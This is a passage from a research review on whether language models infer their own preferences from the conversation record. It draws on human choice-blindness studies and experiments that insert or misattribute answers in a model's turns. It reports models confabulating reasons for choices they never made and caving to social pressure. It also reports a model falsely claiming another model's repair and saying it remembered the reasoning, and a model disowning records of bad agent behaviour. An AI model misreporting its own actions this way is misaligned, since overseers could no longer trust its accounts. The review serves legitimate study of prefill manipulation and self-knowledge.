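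This doesn't account for Wang and Koch's older models, which accepted a claim about their past answers even when the conversation contained no such turn. The kind of text probably matters. A patch contains nearly everything a reader needs to judge it, so the author's name adds little. A bare letter or a point on a scale contains no reasons, so its value as evidence depends almost entirely on who chose it. Khullar and colleagues also asked a different kind of question. They asked the model to rate a piece of work, while the other two experiments asked it to answer again, which makes consistency with an earlier answer relevant.

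Less interesting explanations are also possible, such as the accuracy warning in Kumaran and colleagues' other-model prompt. Model generation may contribute too, since the gap between the model's own position and another AI's was only 5 to 27 percentage points in Wang and Koch's five less suggestible models. A fair test would use the same items and models throughout and show each text in each turn with each label.

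### Is a better rating an attitude?

A model that rates a patch more highly when credited with writing it is judging the patch, not reporting a preference. It may be inferring that it had good reasons for writing the code that way, favouring anything marked as its own, or avoiding a contradiction with its last turn. Only the first explanation resembles self-perception, and even then the model is drawing a conclusion about the code rather than about its own preferences.

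If a poem appears as the assistant's, a model biased towards its own work should rate it more highly. A model that infers its tastes from the conversation should also become more likely to say that it prefers writing poems to fixing code, and to pick a poem as its next task. A bias towards one particular text doesn't imply either of these changes.

Khullar and colleagues' multiple-choice test comes somewhat closer. A model rated every option out of 10, chose one, and rated them all again. If presenting any option as the choice raised its rating equally, the cause would be anchoring, a pull towards whatever answer is in view. Models instead raised their rating of the option they had selected by more than their ratings of the others, on both harmfulness and correctness, although the effect was weaker and less consistent than for code. The test included 1,000 questions with no right answer,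 to reduce the role of knowledge.

This control suits their question but not the question of whether a model reports stored preferences. A model that infers its attitudes from the conversation should also favour an inserted choice if it accepts the choice as its own. If the rating rises more after a real selection, the cause could be a stored preference for that option, which led the model to select it and then affected the second rating.

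*Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) describes the two forms of choice-supportive bias that Zhuang and colleagues found in language models: memory errors that favour the chosen option, and distorted evaluations of neutral features. It warns that agents, models that carry out a task over many steps, may justify a poor early choice. An agent that picked one of two suppliers might later credit that supplier with an advantage the other one had, or treat a neutral fact about it as a strength. Judging a neutral feature is closer to expressing a liking than judging code is, because it has no correct answer. To attribute the bias to self-inference, an experimenter should assign the recorded choice at random and run a second version in which a different agent made the choice.

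### An experiment on preferences

For poems and code, the following design holds the content of the conversation constant:

1. Find pairs of tasks between which the model is nearly indifferent in fresh contexts.
2. Sample its choices with short reasons, and keep one text for each side.
3. Put both texts in every conversation. One stands in the assistant's turn, and the user quotes the other as the reply of another assistant, described as equally capable.
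4. In half the conversations, swap the two texts. Vary which comes first.
5. Ask for a new choice that depends on the same preference, in different words, without mentioning either text.

Let g_p and g_c be the pulls of the words for poems and for code. The log-odds of the choice that fits a taste for poems are

L₁ = s + g_p − g_c + a when the model's own text favours poems, and
L₂ = s + g_p − g_c − a when it favours code,

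so a = (L₁ − L₂)/2. The general context effect cancels even if one text is more persuasive than the other. The user has quoted both sides equally often, so compliance has little to work with.

This version still changes placement along with authorship, and a quotation may have less influence than a full turn. A second version removes that difference by putting both texts in assistant turns. The user says that another assistant wrote one of them during a handover, and the experimenter varies which one, so only the label changes.

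Suppose the placement version gives log-odds of 1.4 and 0.2, and the label version gives 1.0 and 0.6. The estimates of a are then 0.6 for placement and 0.2 for the label. The label estimate would be good evidence that apparent authorship affects a stated preference. The additional 0.4 in the placement estimate could come from a tendency to continue in line with the assistant's turns, from quotation being a weaker format, or from the model discounting the label. If the estimate were zero in the label version but not in the placement version, self-inference would remain possible but unproven.

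In a separate branch, the experimenter should ask the model how good each text is. If the model rates its own text higher but its new choice doesn't change, that would indicate a bias towards its own work rather than an inferred taste. In another condition, the user can assign the side that the assistant argues for. If the model reasons as Bem supposed people do, *a* should be smaller in that condition.

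## Swapping the model's recorded choice

An experimenter can also change what the model appears to have chosen, rather than who appears to have made the choice. Psychologists have used a card trick to do this to people since 2005.

### The card trick

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. Participants pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, the experimenter used a hidden duplicate card to hand over the rejected face instead.

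Participants objected immediately to 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%. Counting suspicions they mentioned afterwards, they caught at most 26%. They caught swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. In most cases, they explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the genuine ones. Some participants cited features that only the swapped-in face had. Others gave reasons that fit only their original choice. For example, one praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Johansson and colleagues called the effect *choice blindness*.

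However, people may notice a swap without mentioning it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version with 41 people, 328 swaps and varied colour photographs. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time but identified 84%, with few false alarms, when they later saw all the pairs and had to pick out the swapped ones. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened after swaps they did not report. Nine of the ten participants who reported no swaps during the task said afterwards that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

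This version shows that people can notice a false record and still go along with it, and a chat assistant might do the same to comply with the user. This version doesn't show that the 2005 participants noticed just as much, because it gave people five seconds to look at the picture before explaining and involved no sleight of hand.

### A choice also reveals a preference

People can explain a choice they did not make without changing their preferences. The usual evidence that choosing changes preferences came from *free-choice* studies, in which people rank a set of items, choose between two they ranked close together, and rank the whole set again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall, which psychologists took as a sign that the choice had changed people's attitudes.

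Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that the same pattern will appear even if nobody's preferences change. A ranking is an imperfect measure of what someone likes, and a choice adds information. People who choose an item probably liked it somewhat more than their first ranking suggested, so they tend to rank it higher the second time.

The problem is easy to reproduce with a model. Suppose an experimenter offers it many pairs of tasks, labelled A and B. In half the pairs the model has a fixed 90% chance of choosing A, and in the other half a fixed 10% chance. Each choice is independent of the ones before it. Overall, the model chooses A half the time. But among the pairs where it has chosen A once, the chance that it chooses A again is

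(0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²) / 0.5 = 0.82

The rate rises from 50% to 82% even though no preference has changed. It rises only because the second figure is limited to pairs in which the model first chose A, and nine out of ten of those are pairs in which it usually chooses A.

Chen and Risen tested their argument on 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half chose before the second ranking and half chose after it. The print a student chose rose between the rankings even in the group that chose later, so the choice can't have caused the rise in that group.

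They also reinterpreted an experiment in which four-year-olds chose between two of three stickers they had rated equally, then between the rejected sticker and the third. The children chose the rejected sticker 37% of the time, close to the 33% or so we should expect if their preferences hadn't changed. If a child prefers A to B despite rating them equally, three orders of preference are possible (ABC, ACB and CAB), and B ranks above C in only one of them. The result looked like evidence that rejecting a sticker made children like it less only when compared with an expected rate of 50%.

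Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's general theorem is incorrect, although a version of it holds in a particular case. The worked example above doesn't rely on the theorem.

### Assigning the record at random

The remedy is to set the recorded choice by coin toss. The toss is unrelated to what the model likes, so the pairs with a recorded A and the pairs with a recorded B contain the same mixture of preferences. If the record has no influence, the model will choose A half the time in both groups. Any difference between the groups beyond chance is an effect of the record.

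The next table extends the example. In the second row, the record shifts the log-odds by 1 towards the option it shows.

| Influence of the record | Chooses A after freely choosing A | Chooses A after a coin sets the record to A | Chooses A after a coin sets the record to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 50% | 50% |
| Shifts log-odds by 1 | 89% | 60% | 40% |

In the free-choice design, the effect of the record is the difference between 89% and 82%, but the experimenter wouldn't normally know the 82%. With random assignment, the effect is the difference between 60% and 40%, and the experimenter measures both.

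Randomly swapping records is equivalent to assigning them at random only if the experimenter swaps half of them. If only 20% are swapped, a recorded A still usually means that the model chose A. In the example, even if the record had no influence, the model would choose A when asked again after 69% of recorded As. An experimenter who swaps fewer than half should compare swapped and unswapped trials that began with the same real choice. If the record had no influence, the model would repeat that choice 82% of the time in both groups.

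Chen and Risen's objection is weaker for a model answering one fixed prompt. A person who picks A may be in a mood for A, and may still be in that mood a minute later. If a model answers immediately, it is in the same state in every run until it samples the answer, so the answer can't reveal a hidden difference between runs. The objection applies more strongly when an experimenter pools different pairs or wordings, as nearly every study does. It also applies more strongly when the model reasons before choosing, because the reasoning differs between runs and may stay in the context.

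### What people prefer after a swap

The card trick comes close to random assignment, because the experimenter decides which face the participant receives. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) used it in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* to test whether people come to prefer a face they wrongly believe they chose. Forty participants each explained six of their choices, but in three of the six the experimenter had handed them the face they rejected. The participants rated both faces, later chose again from the same pairs, and finally rated every face on its own.

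People chose the same face again 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap and 56.6% of the time after a swap. In the final ratings, they rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the other on a 10-point scale without a swap, and 0.2 points higher with one. To address Chen and Risen's objection directly, Johansson and colleagues regrouped the trials by whether the participant had received the left or the right face. This was equivalent to random assignment because they had swapped exactly half the pairs. People strongly favoured whichever face they had received.

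Participants repeated their original choice only 43.8% of the time after swaps they failed to detect, compared with 82.5% after swaps they detected. The 43.8% may overstate the swap's effect, even though these participants believed the false record, because detection was not randomly assigned. People with a weak preference may be both less likely to notice a swap and more likely to choose differently the second time, even without a swap. The 56.6% repeat rate across all swapped trials avoids this problem.

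Another possible cause is that people had spent longer looking at the swapped-in face. In a follow-up, some participants were openly given the face they had rejected and looked at it for ten seconds. They repeated their original choice 78% of the time, compared with about 62% for participants who were given the rejected face as if they had chosen it. The difference was only just significant, with 20 people in each group, but it suggests that believing they had chosen the face affected people's later choices. In an experiment on a model, crediting a text to someone else corresponds to openly giving participants the rejected face.

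Johansson and colleagues think self-perception explains the change better than dissonance does. They relied mainly on pupil measurements, unpublished at the time, that showed no sign of surprise after undetected swaps. Grassi and colleagues' results weaken that argument, although a widened pupil isn't evidence of dissonance.

The change in people's preferences may be short-lived. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 32 people in Singapore, who detected 16.9% of swaps at the time. People rated the face they had originally chosen higher than the other face by 0.91 standard deviations if they had explained their real choice, 0.68 if they had given no explanation, and 0.38 if they had explained a swapped choice. When 25 of them rated the faces again about two weeks later, the three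 differences were nearly equal (0.58, 0.54 and 0.55).

Swaps can also affect views that people presumably care more about. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes a survey of Swedish voters shortly before the 2010 election. The experimenters secretly altered people's answers on 12 political issues, asked them to justify some of the altered answers, and added up a score that favoured the opposing coalition. People noticed about 20% of the alterations. Afterwards, 10% switched their voting intention to the other coalition, and another 22% went from supporting one coalition to being undecided. The total score may have contributed to these changes, since it showed people what their answers added up to.

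### Telling fifteen models that they chose the other answer

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the procedure to the comparisons that developers use to train chat assistants. People pick the better of two AI-written responses, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of response they picked. Wu had 50 people judge 20 pairs each. After four of the pairs, Wu showed them a page with the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice, and asked for their reasons.

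The participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. As with the faces, some of their explanations fit the response they had originally picked. Their choices matched the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, so many of the pairs may have been close to ties, which would make a swap easier to accept. Wu recorded what people said about the swapped response but didn't measure whether they would choose it later.

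Fifteen language models from eight providers then judged 200 pairs from the same dataset. Each model chose a response and explained its choice, and this turn stayed in the context. The user's next message differed between conditions.

| Condition | What the user says next | How often models accepted the other response |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Names the response the model really chose and asks for reasons | Serves as the comparison |
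| Calm misattribution | Uses the same wording but names the other response | At most 1.5% in nine models; 4.1% to 33.0% in six |
| Social pressure | Credits the model with its real choice, but calls the other response much better and suggests reconsidering | Median of 91.4% |

The median for social pressure covers thirteen models. Wu excluded DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B because a coding error had combined pressure with misattribution for both.

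When a model accepted the false attribution, it could reverse its reasons. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 chose response B because it steered the conversation towards practical steps, and called response A unhelpful and repetitive. The user then told the model that it had preferred A and asked what made A stronger. DeepSeek-V3 replied that A was focused and direct, while B introduced a confusing tangent.

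In another condition, the first turn contained only the chosen label, with no reasons. Four of the fifteen models accepted the false attribution significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false attribution, and one accepted fewer than before. Wu's abstract describes a surge in blindness from near zero to over 50%, which fits DeepSeek-R1 but not the models in general.

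Wu concludes that some models only check the user's claim against their earlier text, while others reread the two responses. Another explanation is that models find it harder to go along with the user after giving reasons. To agree that it preferred response A, a model that has just called A repetitive would have to contradict a whole paragraph rather than just the letter "B".

Wu also reports that models accepted the false attribution more often when their preference was "weak", meaning that the model had chosen the response that the dataset's human judges rejected. But a model can disagree with human judges and still choose the same response every time. Measuring each model's preferences in fresh contexts would have tested their strength directly.

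### Contradicting a record and rewriting it

In the card trick, the card in the participant's hand is the only visible record of the choice, and it shows the wrong face. To catch the swap, participants have to compare that face with their memory of the choice or with their own taste. Wu's human participants were in the same position, but the models still had their real choice in the context, and only the user's message was false. A model could catch the error by reading its previous turn, even if it had no preference between the two responses. Wu acknowledges that this turns detection into looking up the answer in the text.

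Accepting the false attribution is also hard to interpret. The model may have overlooked its earlier turn, or it may have read the turn correctly and gone along with the user. The high rate of acceptance under social pressure, where the user described the model's choice accurately, suggests that these models can be very compliant. The two conditions differ, however, because accepting a false account of a choice is a factual error and reconsidering a preference is not.

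Alternatively, a tester can edit the model's own turn so that the context contains no trace of its real choice. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) does this on a small scale, replacing one word throughout a model's partly written reply before the model continues. Wang and Koch's sentence about a previous answer differs from both approaches, because there was no earlier turn for it to contradict.

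A model can do well when the user contradicts the record and be easily swayed when the experimenter rewrites it. Let s be the stored lean towards the option the model really chose, c the pull of its recorded choice, and u the pull of the user's false claim. The log-odds of the real choice are then roughly

s + c − u when the user contradicts the record, and
s − c when the experimenter rewrites it and the user makes no claim.

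If s = 0.5, c = 2 and u = 1, the model sticks to its real choice 82% of the time in the first case and 18% in the second. Because the record has the most influence, the model usually resists the user's claim when the record is accurate, but usually abandons its real choice when the record is false. So the nine models that rejected nearly every false attribution could have firm stored preferences, or they could have none and rely entirely on the record.

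Unlike a person, the model keeps no trace of its choice outside the conversation record, so it can detect a swap only if the substituted turn is one it would rarely or never write. Suppose the model chose poems, and the experimenter replaces that turn with one from another run of the same prompt, in which it chose code. The context is now identical to the one in the run where the model did choose code, so it would object to the record equally often in both cases.

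A model that accepts a rewritten record is only reading the text, as Shkolnikov's models were when they reported the option written into their history, so accepting it isn't a failure of self-knowledge. The test of contextual self-inference is whether the model also becomes more likely to choose code when given a new choice.

### A stronger version of the test

For poems and code, the experiment could run as follows:

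1. Measure the model's preference in fresh contexts for many pairs of tasks, including near-ties and firm preferences.
2. Ask for a choice with a one-sentence reason, repeat this many times, and keep texts for both sides.
3. Toss a coin to decide which text goes into the model's turn. Remove everything else that could reveal a different choice, such as hidden reasoning, a summary or a user's reply that names the option.
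4. In half the conversations, ask the model why it made that choice, without naming the option. In the other half, skip this question.
5. Offer the choice again, with the options relabelled and in both orders. In a separate branch, offer a related choice that the record doesn't mention.
6. Offer the same choices in a fresh context.

The experimenter should take the inserted text from another run even when the coin flip picks the option the model would have chosen. Otherwise, only one side of the comparison has edited text. If the preference is firm, the model may never write a text choosing the disfavoured option. The experimenter then has to request one or write it, and the model may react to how unusual the text is.

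Step 4 separates the effect of having a recorded choice from the effect of defending it. In Johansson and colleagues' 2013 experiment, every participant explained the supposed choice, so it was unclear how much of the change came from believing they had made it and how much from arguing for it. The same question arose with the essays about Putin.

Suppose the log-odds of choosing poems came out like this:

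| Recorded choice | No reasons requested | Reasons requested |
|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Code | −0.3 | −0.9 |

Without reasons, the recorded choice shifts the log-odds by 0.8 in either direction, which is half the difference between the rows. With reasons, half the difference is 1.4, so writing them adds 0.6. To test whether the reasons would persuade the model regardless of who wrote them, the experimenter can paste them into a new conversation as another assistant's words. The effect of the choice alone needs a similar control, with the choice credited to another assistant, because Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's tendency to keep a visible answer disappeared when the user credited the answer to another model.

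The fresh context in step 6 should give log-odds of about 0.5, the average of the two rows in each column, which is the stored lean towards poems. A clear departure from 0.5 would suggest that the two records don't shift the log-odds by equal amounts or that something has carried over between conversations. As in the reset test, a return to 0.5 doesn't show that the shift was superficial, because the fresh context doesn't contain the record. When Taya and colleagues' participants lost their induced preference after two weeks, that was a finding about people because they had kept their memories in the meantime.

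The model's reasons can also be informative. Johansson and colleagues sorted their participants' explanations by whether each one fit the face in the participant's hand, the original face, or both. An experimenter can sort a model's explanations the same way when the choice is between poems and code. In people, a reason that fits the original choice may come from memory. If the record shows that a model chose code but the model explains the choice by praising poetry, the explanation probably comes from either a stored preference for poems or text that the experimenter forgot to remove.

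Finally, the analysis should include every conversation, even those in which the model disputes the record. A model is probably more likely to dispute a record that goes against a firm preference. Excluding those conversations would leave mostly near-ties among the records that go against the model's preference, while the records that agree with it would still include firm preferences. The two groups would no longer have the same mix of preferences that the coin toss was meant to give them.

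## Inserting an opposite answer and seeing whether the model notices or reverts

A model may not accept an answer that an experimenter writes into its turn. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured two such reactions for everyday preferences. *Detection* means that the model says, when asked, that an inserted turn was not its own. *Reversion*, which technical papers call "resistance", means that the model returns to the option it favours in fresh contexts, even though the inserted turn took the other side. In Wu's experiment, the model's real choice stayed in the conversation and contradicted the user's false claim, whereas here the inserted answer is the only one in the conversation.

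### Choosing preferences to contradict

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 write 3,000 short questions such as "Mountains or beaches?" and kept 1,527 after removing near-duplicates. They excluded political questions, moral dilemmas and questions with a correct answer. A model may disavow an inserted wish for power because it was trained to reject such wishes, even if it hasn't detected that someone else wrote the text. Its training is less likely to make it reject an inserted preference for beaches.

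GPT-5 also wrote seven paraphrases of every question, each pressing for a choice. Wang and colleagues kept a question for a model only if it picked the same option all seven times. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5, 673 for Gemini 3 Flash and 346 for DeepSeek V3. Eight models had enough stable preferences and could be given the start of an answer to continue. Each model had its own set of questions, so the results can't be used to rank the models.

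A model that always took the first option could have passed the filter, because the paraphrasing instructions didn't ask for the options in both orders and the sample paraphrases all kept the same order. Seven matching answers also don't establish how strong a preference is, since a model that picks an option 80% of the time will pick it seven times in a row in 21% of cases.

### Three places to insert the text

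When asked to choose between indie games and blockbuster games, Claude Opus 4.5 picked indie games. Wang and colleagues inserted the opposite view in three ways:

- *In the reasoning*, they put a few sentences that weighed the two options, leaned towards blockbusters and broke off mid-sentence. The model had to continue the reasoning and then answer.
- *At the start of the answer*, they put about 25 words in praise of blockbusters, also cut off mid-sentence.
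- *In an earlier turn*, they put a complete reply that chose blockbusters. The user then said "Got it" and asked for one final answer.

In the published examples, Opus ended up choosing indie games all three times.

Wang and colleagues had the tested model write these insertions. Claude Haiku 4.5 then read each one and predicted which option it favoured, and the researchers dropped any it got wrong. GPT-5 judged which option the model finally chose. It counted a hedged answer as reversion if the hedging moved away from the inserted view, so some reversions did not fully return to the baseline. The researchers waited until the model had answered before asking whether any of its earlier text had been inserted. The model had to reply "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

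Wang and colleagues couldn't write into the Claude models' hidden reasoning, so they imitated the "reasoning" insertion by opening a block labelled as thinking in the visible answer. They acknowledge that the two aren't equivalent.

### Detection and reversion are different results

Wang and colleagues report detection as *balanced accuracy*, the average of how often the model flags inserted text and how often it accepts untouched text as its own. Guessing gives 50%. With altered reasoning, Opus 4.5 scored 67.6%. It accepted every untouched answer but flagged only 35.2% of the insertions. It reverted in 48.6% of cases.

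The table shows how Opus 4.5 responded to text that opposed its preference.

| Where the text was | Flagged as inserted | Reverted without flagging | Flagged, but kept the inserted view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 25% | 11% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 12% | 28% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 28% | 4% |

Across all models, insertion types and directions, detection accuracy and reversion were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). Several models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, almost never flagged an insertion but still sometimes reverted. An experimenter therefore can't use one measure in place of the other.

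That correlation is across models and conditions, and the two reactions can still be correlated within one model's conversations. Subtracting figures in the table shows that Opus reverted in about two thirds of the conversations where it flagged altered reasoning, and in fewer than 40% of the others. The model may find it easier to reject text that it recognises as not its own. But the detection question came last, so a model that had reverted could see that its final answer contradicted the earlier text, and might have flagged the text for that reason. When Wang and colleagues let Opus reason about the detection question, half of its explanations for flagging an earlier turn mentioned such a contradiction.

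The wording of the question also has a large effect. When text was inserted in earlier turns, Opus detected it at near chance with the standard question, but reached about 70% balanced accuracy when it could reason first or when the question explained how insertion works. So if a model fails to flag inserted text in one test, that is weak evidence that it can't detect insertions.

Models also seldom mention tampering unprompted. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in existing conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Each model mentioned tampering in under 1% of its replies. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by Africa, Souly and colleagues, also found that models rarely showed awareness of tampering unprompted. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a model has accepted an inserted answer just because it doesn't mention the change.

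Inserted text may affect a model even when the model never mentions it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how widely models spread their probabilities over the next token while reading different answers to the same 20 prompts. All five models they compared were more certain when reading their own answers than any other model's. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. In Llama 3.1 70B, explicit reports of insertion relied on a different internal mechanism from the one that linked surprising text to uncertainty, and G. and Lindsey could flip those reports by changing the model's activations. These results are another reason to record what the model says about an insertion separately from what it does next.

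### What reversion shows

After the earlier-turn insertion, the conversation contains a choice of blockbusters but not of indie games. If the model then answers "indie games", it isn't following the inserted choice. A disposition in the weights may have outweighed it, as we should expect from a stored preference with a large enough s.

The user's request for one final answer could also make the model change its answer, regardless of what it had said before. The inserted text might also weaken its own case, since the reply in favour of blockbusters mentioned the charm of indie games. Wang and colleagues controlled for both by inserting text that supported the model's usual choice. If the follow-up question or the act of inserting text were responsible, the model should switch away from these *same-direction* insertions about as often as from opposite ones.

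All eight models were significantly more likely to move away from the inserted view after opposite-direction text than after same-direction text. The odds of moving away (the probability of moving away divided by the probability of not doing so) were between 6.5 times (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 32.4 times (Claude Opus 4.5) as high. If a model moved away from same-direction text 3% of the time, these ratios would mean it moved away from opposite-direction text 17% and 50% of the time, respectively.

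The formula L = s + c·e, where s is the stored lean and c is the pull of the inserted text, shows what the ratio measures. After opposite-direction text, the log-odds of moving away from the inserted view are s − c. After same-direction text, moving away means choosing the option the model normally rejects, so the log-odds are −s − c. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2s, so c cancels out and the ratio measures the stored lean. The average of the two log-odds is −c.

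As a rough illustration, suppose Opus moved away from altered reasoning 48.6% of the time when the reasoning opposed its preference and 3% of the time when the reasoning agreed with it. Then s is 1.7 and c is 1.8, so the lean and the insertion have about the same strength. An s of 1.7 corresponds to choosing the favoured option 85% of the time in a fresh context, which seems low for questions that the model answered the same way seven times out of seven. Pooling questions with different leans lowers the estimate, and counting hedged answers as reversions may lower it too. The effects of the lean and the insertion may also not simply add.

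Questions that the filter had excluded give better evidence that reversion depends on a stored preference. Wang and colleagues grouped questions by how many of Opus's seven baseline answers agreed, then inserted text favoring the opposite answer. For all three kinds of insertion, Opus reverted much more often when more of its baseline answers agreed, but it detected the insertion about as often. The inserted text therefore moved the model more easily where its baseline was weak. This doesn't establish Bem's condition about weak internal cues, because a constant c would produce the same pattern.

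The gap between the measures was even larger on a set of 331 questions about ethics and the model's own conduct. With altered reasoning, Opus reverted in 86.8% of cases, but its detection accuracy was 52.7%. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or treated the inserted answer as its own mistake. In one conversation, the inserted answer was that waking a niece for school is wrong. Opus reversed the verdict and described its first response as overthinking.

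Opus did the same with ordinary preferences. When the inserted answer was an open-plan office, Opus switched to a private nook and said its first answer "leaned toward what sounds good socially". Opus hadn't written that answer, so this explanation can't be a memory of its motives. It resembles the reasons people gave for faces they hadn't chosen, except that Opus accepted the choice as its own and still rejected it. A model can therefore treat an inserted answer as its own without adopting the preference it implies.

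The disposition that makes a model revert to its usual answer may not be a taste for indie games. It could be a habit of choosing the first option, if that habit produced the usual answer, or the assistant persona's tendency to give a stock answer. The baseline has to rule out these alternatives because inserting an opposite answer can't distinguish them from a taste for indie games.

### Why keeping the inserted view isn't proof of self-inference

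If the model stays with blockbusters, it may have inferred from its apparent answer that it likes them. But several rival explanations predict the same result, and how well each one applies varies across the three insertions.

Text cut off mid-sentence is the weakest test, because the model has to finish the sentence before it can disagree. In one example, the inserted opening argued for colour-coded folders and broke off partway through comparing them with text labels. Opus completed the comparison in favour of colours, then said it would lean towards text labels. A shorter reply might have ended before Opus switched. Some openings praised an option without choosing it, such as one about the attractions of a weekend in the city. A model can continue that praise without expressing any preference.

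In 28% of the start-of-answer cases, Opus kept the inserted view but later said that some of the text wasn't its own. If it already saw the text that way while answering, it was following words that it didn't accept as evidence about itself. This isn't certain, because Opus was only asked afterwards. But a general context effect easily explains these cases, since it can occur whether or not the model accepts the text as such evidence.

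The earlier-turn insertion is closer to a test of self-inference because the model writes a new reply. But consistency, compliance or the arguments in the inserted reply could also make the model stick with blockbusters. Wang and colleagues didn't run a version that credited the same text to another assistant, so their results measure only the text's total effect. An experimenter could add that version and then ask for a related choice, such as which of two new games the model would rather discuss.

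### Style, success and hidden tags

A model that flags inserted text may be reacting to features that have little to do with who wrote it. Wang and colleagues tested style by having other models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2, reword the insertions while keeping the same arguments. Rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. It had no consistent effect on reversion. Compared with rewording, the direction of the text mattered much more for reversion and less for detection, at least in the Claude models.

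Text that a model writes on request may not match its usual style. Asked to choose between a wildflower garden and a manicured lawn, Opus naturally replied "Wildflower garden", while the inserted turn was a long paragraph about lawns. When Wang and colleagues gave the model five of its own natural answers to imitate when writing insertions, detection fell to 6% for altered reasoning and to zero for the other two insertions. Reversion fell too, but by less. So style accounts for most of the detection in the main experiment, even though the tested model wrote the insertions.

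Some models miss very obvious differences. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the insertions in pirate dialect, Opus 4.5 flagged 93% of them, but DeepSeek V3 flagged none of 2,076. A low detection rate from a model like DeepSeek V3 therefore isn't evidence that the inserted text sounds like its own.

The model's explanations can also mislead. In 97% of the cases where Opus flagged altered reasoning, it cited an odd structure, mainly the visible thinking block. But the published examples of untouched answers contain the same kind of block, and Opus flagged no untouched answers, so the block alone can't explain the flags. For the start-of-answer insertions, 57% of the explanations mentioned experiences or preferences that Opus said it lacked, such as a taste for chewy sweets. A preference experiment should avoid such claims in its inserted text, or use them equally on both sides.

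In tests on longer records of models fixing software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a record as their own if the fix had worked. In one case, Gemini claimed a repair that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made and said it remembered the whole thinking process. In a test of preferences, a model might similarly claim a well-argued essay and disown a clumsy one, so the texts for the two sides should be of similar quality.

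The test software created the hidden tags by adding a coded identifier to the end of GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded saved conversations. The program's transcript viewer didn't show the tags, but Opus 4.5 received them and sometimes cited them as a sign of tampering. Removing them changed Opus's attribution rate on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points, with about 100 transcripts in each condition. Experimenters should therefore inspect the raw text sent to the model, not just the transcript in the viewer.

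Suspicion of being tested may also change a model's answers, and the size and direction of the effect vary between models, according to research reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

### Controls for a preference experiment

The comparisons below keep most of these explanations apart.

| Comparison | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| Opposite-direction and same-direction insertions | Effects of inserting any text, and of asking the model to answer again |
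| Requested text and text in the model's natural style | Unusual wording, length or format |
| Inserted and untouched transcripts | A habit of answering "not me" to everything |
| The same text as the model's own and as another assistant's | A general context effect |

Detection rates are hard to interpret without untouched transcripts for comparison. On the records of software repairs, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned other models' work almost every time, but it also disowned most of its own successful work. In another test, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of records in which an AI agent behaved badly. Wang and colleagues had no records of Opus itself behaving that way, so they couldn't tell how much of this was recognition and how much was a refusal to own bad behaviour.

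The detection question should come after the preference question, because mentioning insertion changes the result. When a system message warned Opus 4.5 that some of its text might not be its own, it reverted from inserted opposite-direction text more often, by 17 to 45 percentage points. The warning also raised the rate at which Opus moved away from its own previous answer in conversations with no inserted text, from 1% to 12%.

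If the model reverts to its original answer before it is asked whether it wrote the inserted one, it can notice the contradiction between them. An experimenter can account for this by splitting the conversation into two separate branches after the inserted answer. In the first, the model chooses again and is then asked about authorship. In the second, it is asked about authorship immediately. If the model flags the inserted answer more often in the first branch, its own change of answer is probably contributing.

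Newer models need fresh measurements because the preference results stop at models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 concern authorship of transcripts, not preferences. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 reports a minor regression from Sonnet 4.6 in susceptibility to prefilled text, but it concerns alignment and provides little evidence about tastes. Anthropic's limits on prefilled text prevent outsiders from using the two mid-sentence insertions on Claude 4.6 and later models. Outsiders can still insert an answer in an earlier turn, which is the most useful of the three methods for testing self-inference.

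## Changing the internal state while the text stays the same

Every design so far changes the text of a conversation. An experimenter with access to a model's internals can instead keep the text the same and change the activations at some of the earlier words. If the model's statements about itself depend only on the text, they should stay the same. If they change, they also depend on something in the model's earlier activations.

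The weakness in this argument is that a model also uses its activations to process text, so changing them may change how it interprets a sentence. A good experiment has to check for that too.

### How an earlier change reaches a later turn

A model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the token's activations, using information cached from earlier tokens. If an experimenter alters the activations at an early sentence, the altered values go into the cache. The model uses them when it processes a question two turns later, even if the experimenter has stopped altering anything by then.

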